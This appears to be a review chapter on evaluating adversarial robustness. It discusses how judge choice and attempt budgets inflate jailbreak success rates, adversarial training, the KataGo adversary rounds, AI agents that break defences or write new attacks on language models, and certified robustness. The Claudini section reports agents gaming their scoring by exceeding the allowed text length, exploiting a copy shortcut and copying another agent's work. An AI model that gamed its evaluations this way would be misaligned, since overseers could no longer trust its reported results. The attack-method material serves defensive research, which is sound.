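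*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that one automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. The judges would do better across all answers, but the flagged answers determine the attack success rate, so accuracy on those matters more here.

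In one comparison from that study, the repeated-sampling attack had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed. This correction is rough, since a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have at least one real success. The researchers therefore advised testers to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues had dealt with the problem in 2024 by checking every flagged answer by hand.

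Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter without any jailbreak at all. They asked Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, in the original wording, and scored the answers in several ways:

| How they judged success | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model with detailed scoring rules | 50% |
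| An informal check by hand | about 42% |

Some of the answers without a refusal were incoherent. The manual check relied on one person's judgement, but even the figure from that check means that a refusal at the first attempt did not guarantee a refusal at all 100 attempts.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of two attack success rates sound. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

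Their main example of a failure of the first condition comes from a 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the old one had only one answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The comparison was therefore not good evidence that the new attack was better.

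Chouldechova and colleagues suggested that any attack that uses many attempts should have to beat plain repetition of the original request. On Llama 2 7B, repeating each request 50 times at a high temperature succeeded on 83% of requests, while the best of 17 published attacks had a reported rate of 88%. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the other attacks had scored below 60% on that model. Some attacks do beat repetition, however. Hughes and colleagues found that trying 500 altered versions of a request succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as repeating it 500 times on each of three leading models.

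A comparison between two attacks may be unfair even when both get the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. The first had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and the second had 32% with one. When each attack was allowed at most five answers, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. But this limit also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of the number of answers. Attacks may also use very different amounts of computation to prepare each attempt.

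A judge can violate the second condition even if it is equally accurate on both systems. The expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × r + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − r)

where r is the true success rate. Suppose r is 50% for two models. On one, the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet one appears 14 points safer. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore asked testers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

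Both problems affect attacks that unfold over a conversation, where each message builds on the model's earlier replies. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-tested five such attacks on the 159 HarmBench requests. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges per request and its own judge. They then either cut the limit to 10 exchanges, with no fresh starts after a failure, or kept the larger budget and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The results on GPT-5 were:

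| Attack | Original settings | At most 10 exchanges | Three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% |

Foot-In-The-Door ranked second under its own judge, first under the smaller budget and last when all three judges had to agree. Requiring agreement may reject some real successes, so the last column doesn't necessarily show the true rate. But Chain of Attack's apparent lead of more than 20 points over X-Teaming depended on its judge, and it trailed by 17 points when all three had to agree.

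## Retraining a model on its failures and attacking it again

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters each batch of training images to raise the current network's loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise, over the weights, the average over images of [the maximum of L(x′, y) over all allowed x′]

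The inner attack searches for the allowed change to each image that most increases the network's loss, and the outer update trains the network on the changed image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can only estimate this maximum, so the network learns to resist the changes PGD finds, which may not be the worst ones.

### Stored attacks and fresh ones

It would be cheaper to attack the model once, store the adversarial examples and train on those. A small example shows why this tends to fail. Take an input with two values, a = 1 and b = 0.2, and a classifier that correctly answers "yes" because a + 5b is positive. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.4 moves the input to (0.6, −0.2), where the score is −0.4 and the answer is wrong. The table compares this classifier with two others that get the stored example right:

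| Score | Original input | Stored attack | Worst allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 5b | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| a − 2b | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second classifier does best on the stored attack, but a new attack that raises b defeats it. Only the third classifier is robust. If the attack runs again after every small update, it lowers b when b's weight is positive and raises b when the weight is negative. Each update pushes the weight back towards zero, so the classifier learns to ignore b.

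Real networks show the same difference. Defences trained on stored attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks, while Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained on fresh PGD examples, held up well under AutoAttack. That result applies to l-infinity changes of the size used in training.

### When one-step training collapses

Running PGD on every batch makes training take about ten times as much compute, so many researchers use a single FGSM step instead. This can cause *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network stays robust to FGSM but suddenly loses its robustness to PGD.

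Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at an ε of 8/255. Its accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training images. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the errors.

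Under three steps of PGD, a slightly stronger test, measured accuracy rose to 86% during the collapse. This is gradient masking, and a designer who checked the network with a short attack would have missed the failure.

Pan compared the current weights with a running average of recent weights to find out why training doesn't correct the problem. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

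Pan's explanation for how the weights got there is less secure. Pan attributes the movement to random drift, which averaging would cancel out, but also found that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and eventually carries the average with it. The flat path explains why the network stays collapsed better than it explains why the network collapses.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value on a small held-out set. Pan combined this with a one-step method that keeps the network's outputs on original and altered images close together. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

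| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |
| Pan's one-step method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |

(The FGSM network scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the best version from each run, which may predate the collapse.)

Pan's method took about half as long as multi-step PGD. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and with resets none of four did. Pan noted that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.94%.

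### Retraining a superhuman Go program

Pan's training set had 49,000 images and each run went through it 100 times, so each run trained the network on 4.9 million newly altered images. When each new attack takes a lot of computation, designers can run only a few rounds. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tracked such rounds in detail for KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go.

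Go players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future positions. Researchers measure the search in *visits* per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64. Even so, an earlier adversary had beaten it in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Tseng and colleagues call this a *cyclic attack*. The adversary otherwise plays weakly and loses to human amateurs.

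Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. Each adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of the program. It could use the program's network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the weights or gradients. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

#### Training on known positions

As a first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from hand-written cyclic positions. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search. A retrained adversary then won 47% of games against that version when it searched with 4,096 visits per move.

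Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo. One used a cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other won 91% at 512 visits with a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the two adversaries' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%, but another cyclic adversary beat the May version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

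#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training an adversary. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary, which started from the previous one, then trained against the improved program. The adversaries faced a program that used little search at first and more as they began to win:

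| Round | Training the program (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. In every round, the program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating earlier adversaries.

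The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the program unless it used very little search. But the ninth adversary beat every earlier version of the program, even at 4,096 visits. Those versions had weaknesses that their own adversaries had missed, either because the adversaries' training got stuck or, in rounds 6 and 8, perhaps because it was short. A low win rate for the newest adversary can therefore reflect a worse attack rather than a better defence, and testing new attacks on old versions helps distinguish the two.

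The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits. Two other adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate versions, also won most games when the program used 512 visits. Retraining also made the program weaker against the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

#### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Some people had blamed the cyclic weakness on the convolutional design, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, whereas a transformer can compare distant points directly. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits, but after further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

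The next table gives the results of the new adversaries against all three defences. The compute column compares each adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the program's.

| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's compute | Win rate (visits used by the program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
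| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, another separate adversary | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

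(The transformer's figure is high because the program itself had relatively little training.)

None of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary. Every attack in the table except the gift attack was cyclic, though the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues judged that a person who knew how to beat one version of the cyclic attack would almost certainly know how to beat the others, but the program did not generalise in this way.

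### What the failure of old attacks shows

KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. Cyclic positions vary in an enormous number of ways and rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so it handles them with many separate flaws. An adversary probably finds one or two of these flaws and learns to exploit them, after which its training does little to push it toward others.

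Suppose a program has 1,000 such flaws, each adversary exploits one, and retraining removes that flaw and nine similar ones. After nine rounds, every old adversary would fail, but 910 flaws would remain. The fall from 65% to 3% therefore shows that KataGo learned to handle one adversary's attack, but gives little evidence of how many other attacks would work.

Retraining may also teach a network to defend against only the last part of an attack. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer, posting as lightvector, reported that an early retrained network had improved mainly in positions close to the final capture. An opponent could still win by making the capture inevitable many moves earlier. Testing only positions from just before the capture would not have revealed this weakness.

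A better measure of progress is how much computation it takes to find the next attack that works. By this measure, the nine rounds had mixed results. One of the separate adversaries won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, so the final program seems harder to attack when it searches more. That conclusion is uncertain, because the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

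Later work on Go programs has not settled the question. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that started from positions already containing a ring, the original adversary won 70.44% against a convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

The mixed network clearly handles these positions better. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary before it lost to a retrained one. The KataGo project began moving its training to transformers in August 2026, but the earlier results give little reason to expect that change alone to remove the cyclic weakness.

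### Attacks that training left out

Adversarial training on images has a similar limit, even when the attacks are newly generated. A network trained against changes of one size may fail against larger ones, as Durgule's networks did, and robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. Attackers can also bend an image slightly or shift its colours, and a norm-based bound may not cover those changes.

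*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Newer defences had improved average accuracy across the attacks, but under the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. The worst case includes every attack at its highest strength, so it depends on the maximum the tester chose. Talluri compared leading CIFAR-10 models across norms and found that their worst-case robust accuracy was 23.5 points below their average.

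Designers who train a model on every known attack at once have to start again whenever someone invents a new one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied how to update an existing model instead. Their goal is to keep the model's worst-case loss over all known attacks below a loose limit for a fixed period after a new attack is discovered, and below a stricter limit after that.

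They trained each model for 100 epochs against the first attack and for 10 more after each new attack. Training only on the newest attack made the model lose robustness to the older ones. To reduce this forgetting, they added a penalty:

training loss + λ × average over images of [the maximum of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ over all allowed x′]

Here h gives the network's logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes in the logits when an attacker changes the image. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the largest logit changes the two attacks can cause, averaged over images, plus a term for sampling error.

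The penalty raised accuracy by 5.48 points when the attacker could choose the worst of three attacks for each image: an l2 change, a spatial distortion or a colour change. Dai and colleagues ran the attacks afresh on the updated model, which tests forgetting better than replaying old adversarial examples. They also tried a penalty based on random noise, which needs less computation. It helped in the first stage of training, but the attack-based penalty was needed to keep the model robust during later updates.

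Talluri pointed out that this method gives no guarantee against types of attack the model wasn't trained on. The theorem doesn't give one either, because its limit depends on how far the new attack can move the logits, which the defender can't measure until someone discovers the attack.

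## AI agents that write new attacks

A model's measured robustness figure depends on which attacks people had invented when it was tested and how much work they put into running them. If the model stays the same, later attacks can only lower the figure.

*AgentDyn* (2026) planted instructions in the data that AI agents read, using three standard attack templates. None succeeded more than 5.0% of the time on any of three recent models. Attacks adapted by hand did slightly better, succeeding 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks currently lag behind defences and that finding strong attacks remains an open problem. The automated search in the earlier test of twelve defences supports this reading, since it succeeded against GPT-5 mini in 75% of cases. That search used a different benchmark, so the rates aren't directly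 comparable, but the 2.1% rate clearly doesn't show what a better attacker could do.

Some testers now report how much time or money an attacker needs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how long an expert takes to find a *universal jailbreak*, which works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, this time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, though AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. The higher figure is for two models on which FAR.AI's attacks found none.

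These measures depend on the price of labour. Suppose a new model takes forty times as many hours of expert work to break as an old one. If an AI agent can do that work at a fortieth of the hourly price, breaking the new model costs the same as breaking the old one did.

A robustness figure also applies only to the model version that was tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness against the same attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. An operator who relied on the Fable 5 result would have overestimated the robustness of Fable 5.1.

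### Seventy-five defences for an agent to break

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break image defences without human help. Each model worked as an agent that could read files, run code and choose its next action from the results. It received a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change each one, and had to return the altered images. Scoring the attack only requires running the defence on these images and counting the errors.

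To collect real defences, Carlini and colleagues searched almost all of 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. Software narrowed these to 1,652 that seemed to propose defences, and the researchers chose 211 of those that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got the code for 46 papers working, which gave them 51 implementations.

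They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, in which the teachers had rewritten published defences to make the code short and clear. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images. The published results were:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
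| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Someone who tested only on the exercises would have missed most of the improvement.

An earlier version of the paper shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It then made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack work on 11. It never got as far as attacking the other 29 defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy.

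The 37% is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps well over half its ordinary accuracy under the strongest known attacks, so it would not count as broken. If a defence with 90% ordinary accuracy is claimed to keep 80% under attack and an agent reduces this to 50%, the agent has refuted the claim, but the result does not count as a break. Carlini and colleagues also cautioned that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings of some defences, so a break in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

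Researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, and the models might have seen these in training. Giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate, so having seen the attacks before probably helped little. A stronger agent might make better use of such a paper.

These scores are now old. The public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest model in the published paper's headline results is Opus 4. Newer agents have shown much more skill with real code. In *ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Some of these were in the Linux kernel and the V8 JavaScript engine, both far larger than a typical research program. Breaking an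 image classifier is a different task, but most of the 2025 attacks failed because the agents had trouble with real code. Current agents would therefore probably break well over 37% of the defences that can be broken.

### An agent that improves the attack algorithm

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave an agent a narrower task. Many white-box attacks on language models search for a short piece of text that, when added to a prompt, makes the model produce a chosen output. The agent's job was to write a better search algorithm. It repeated these steps:

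1. Read the code and results of earlier methods.
2. Propose a new method.
3. Write it as a program.
4. Run it with a fixed amount of computation.
5. Use the result to decide what to try next.

The agent started with a library of more than 30 published attacks, and its methods were tested on outputs it had not seen during development. Panfilov and colleagues gave every method the same number of arithmetic operations and the same length of added text, so none could win just by running longer. To make the comparison fairer, they also used a standard tuning program to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 older attacks.

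In the first test, the agent's best attack got past a safeguard model, which screens messages for harmful content, on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best older attack. In the second, the agent's attack succeeded in all 50 cases against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best tuned older attack. The agent had developed this attack on three unrelated models, using random sequences as the chosen outputs, so it had not tailored the attack to MetaSecAlign or to prompt injection.

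An earlier version of the paper reported 40% for the agent's best attack on the safeguard and at most 10% for older attacks. Anyone who used those figures to judge the safeguard would have had to revise them within the year, although the model had not changed.

#### Where the new attacks lost

The agent's attacks did not beat the older ones in every case. The next table gives the average loss on unseen random outputs, where lower is better for the attacker. A loss of 0.27 means the model gives each piece of the chosen output a typical probability of about 76%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%.

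| Model under attack | Best older attack on that model | Agent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in development) | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in development) | 0.27 | 1.41 |

The comparison puts the agent's attack at somewhat of a disadvantage, because each figure in the middle column comes from whichever older attack did best on that model. Averaged over the five models, the agent's attack scored 1.85, lower than the best single older attack at 2.51. But a tester who replaced the older attacks with the new one would have overestimated the robustness of two of these models, so it makes sense to run them all.

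#### What the agent took from earlier work

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and another model, Kimi K2.6, separately arrived at essentially the same combination. The agents' more original ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search improving again. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. They suggested that their set-up may partly explain this, since the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher can examine a failure halfway through.

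They also tested how much the agent depended on the library by giving it only one earlier attack to start from. Its best loss on the development outputs was then 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library and 1.70 for the best tuned older attack. So with only one earlier attack, the agent did not beat what people had already built. Even in this test, it may have known about other published attacks from its training. In one such run, the agent also found another agent's work on the same computers and started to copy it, so the researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

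#### Lower scores without better attacks

In a long run against the safeguard, the agent eventually stopped finding real improvements and started to exploit the scoring. It used more added text than the rules allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to score well, and began new runs from the results of old ones. The loss on the development task fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but these changes did not help on held-out requests.

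Held-out tests don't catch every such trick. In the random-output task, GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that the added text was long enough to include a copy of the chosen output, and started its search from that copy. This shortcut works for any output, so testing on new outputs could not reveal it. GPT-5.5's method had a loss of 0.04 on unseen outputs, compared with 0.26 for Opus 4.6 and 0.24 for Kimi K2.6. On MetaSecAlign, the same method did worse than the best tuned older attack.

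### Should every new defence face an agent?

Panfilov and colleagues proposed that a defence should, at minimum, survive an agent's search for attacks before it is considered credible. The main advantage is that adaptive testing would depend less on finding a skilled person with time to spare. Their agents ran on subscriptions that cost between $20 and $200, and each run used five graphics processors. With GPT-5.5, 100 experiments took roughly 32 hours, or about 19 minutes each. Other testers can run the same instructions on another defence. An agent can also write a component that the task requires, whereas earlier automated tools could only choose from a fixed set.

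The proposal is easiest for designers to follow because they have full access to their own models. Outsiders usually can't get the gradients of a commercial model. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives this as a reason that white-box attacks cannot serve as a scalable benchmark for such models. An agent can work without gradients if it has a score to improve. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites an attack program, runs it against the target models, and keeps or undoes each change according to a score based on three judge models. This approach extends the idea to closed models, but the results depend on the judges, and the agent may learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

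Results also depend heavily on which agent is used. In the random-output task, GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut had a loss of 2.10 on unseen outputs, only a little better than the 2.45 of the best tuned older attack. GLM 5.1 reached only 3.64. A defence could therefore pass with one agent and fail with another, and a designer who is allowed to choose the agent can choose a weak one. Using several agents helps, since Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks when they pooled three AI attackers as when they used the best one alone.

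If an agent test were required, designers could also keep whichever version of their defence happened to pass, as they can with AutoAttack. An agent is harder to fool this way than AutoAttack's four fixed attacks because it can respond to the defence, but the library experiment suggests that it mostly uses known ideas. A defence that blocks all the known ideas might pass and still fail against a person who has a new one.

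When an agent's attack succeeds, the designer still has to work out why. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) notes that earlier automated systems record which attacks worked but don't state the conditions that made them work. The system it describes instead stores explanations that later evidence can refute. These could help a designer fix the underlying weakness instead of blocking only one attack at a time, as retraining KataGo against each new adversary did.

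A failed agent search is easier to interpret if the report gives the version of the defended model, the agent, the computing budget and the date. For example, someone who later reads "no successful attack in 100 experiments by Claude Opus 4.6" knows what to repeat with a newer agent. That may be possible soon after the report is published, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by June 2026.

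## What mathematical proofs of robustness add, and where they stop

A better attack, whether a person or an AI agent writes it, can only lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, while a proof can raise the lower bound. Suppose a network still classifies 40 of 100 test images correctly under an attack, and a verifier proves that no allowed change can make the network misclassify 35 of those 40. True robust accuracy on the 100 images is then between 35% and 40%, and no later attack under the same threat model can bring measured accuracy below 35%. For each of the other five images, either the attack missed a change that causes an error, or the network is robust and the verifier could not prove it.

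### Exact verification and interval bounds

Many networks are built from *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on or off, the network reduces to a weighted sum, whose lowest margin is easy to find. An exact verifier can work through the on-off patterns one at a time, but 30 neurons that could each be on or off give about a billion patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

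*Interval bound propagation* is much cheaper. It follows only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose an attacker can set a quantity u anywhere between −1 and 1, and a network has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(u)

h₂ = ReLU(−u)

margin = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The neurons h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, so the interval method gives a lowest margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and cannot certify the network. But h₁ reaches 1 only when u is 1, and h₂ only when u is −1. The true lowest margin is 0.5. The bound is loose because the method assumes both neurons can equal 1 for the same input.

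If u can move by at most ε from zero, the network is robust for any ε below 1.5, but the interval method proves this only for ε below 0.75. Between those values, the attack finds no error because none exists, yet the interval method cannot prove that the network is robust.

Splitting the problem by the sign of u removes the looseness here. h₂ is zero when u is positive and h₁ is zero when u is negative, and in both cases the interval bound on the margin is 0.5. Modern verifiers work this way, computing quick bounds, splitting the cases that remain undecided, and repeating until they have settled every case or run out of time.

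### Attack and proof on the same network

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested a verifier of this kind on a seven-layer network trained with ordinary adversarial training. The network kept 41.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust. If those ten are typical, it could still succeed on up to about 26% of images. At 1,000 seconds each, the full 10,000-image test set would take 116 days.

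Designers who want proofs therefore train the network to make its bounds tight. They add the interval method's worst-case loss to the training loss, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Training with tighter bounding methods has given worse results, which earlier work cited by Melis and colleagues attributed to the less smooth loss these methods produce.

The best recent methods combine the interval loss with a loss from attacked images. In Melis and colleagues' method, the second loss trains the network to match an adversarially trained one. As they gave the interval loss less weight on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, accuracy rose with and without an attack. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, rose at first and then collapsed.

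Their networks gave these results:

| Data and l-infinity limit | No attack | AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack's and the verifier's bounds on robust accuracy differ by 0.85 points, or about 85 test images. For each of these images, either the attack missed an error or the verifier failed to prove that the network was robust. At 2/255 the gap is 3.31 points. The results do not show how much of either gap comes from weak attacks and how much from loose proofs.

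Even a gap of a few points between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy can leave it unclear which of two methods is more robust. In a controlled test at 2/255, the method of Melis and colleagues kept 68.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier proved 65.20%. A rival method kept 69.97%, but the verifier proved only 59.80%. The rival's true robust accuracy could be almost five points higher than theirs or more than eight points lower.

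The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised design. The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attacks at the same limit. Because that network has no comparable proof, the 33-point difference compares two different networks and does not show the gap between the lower and upper bounds on one network's robustness.

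Part of the difference arises because making a network provable lowers its accuracy. At 8/255, the provable network of Melis and colleagues was 5.3 points less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network it learned from, and almost 20 points less accurate on unaltered images. Loose proofs also contribute to the difference, since the verifier could prove nothing about the adversarially trained network.

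Weak attacks probably explain less of the difference. At the same limit, AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.85% of images for the provable network in the table. But that network was trained to be easy to analyse, which may also make its errors easier for attacks to find, so the narrow gap is only indirect evidence about the leading networks.

### Certifying a majority vote

*Randomised smoothing* adds bell-curve noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary *base classifier*, and returns the most common answer. It doesn't require analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how much an attacker must alter the image before that answer can change.

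Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the base classifier labels a share p of noisy copies "cat". An attacker moves the image by an l2 distance r. The proof assumes the worst base classifier consistent with p, whose "cat" region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve.

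Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. The flat boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the share of "cat" answers is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the base classifier still labels at least 75% of the noisy copies "cat". The actual safe distance may be larger, because the certified radius is calculated for the worst possible shape of the classifier's "cat" region.

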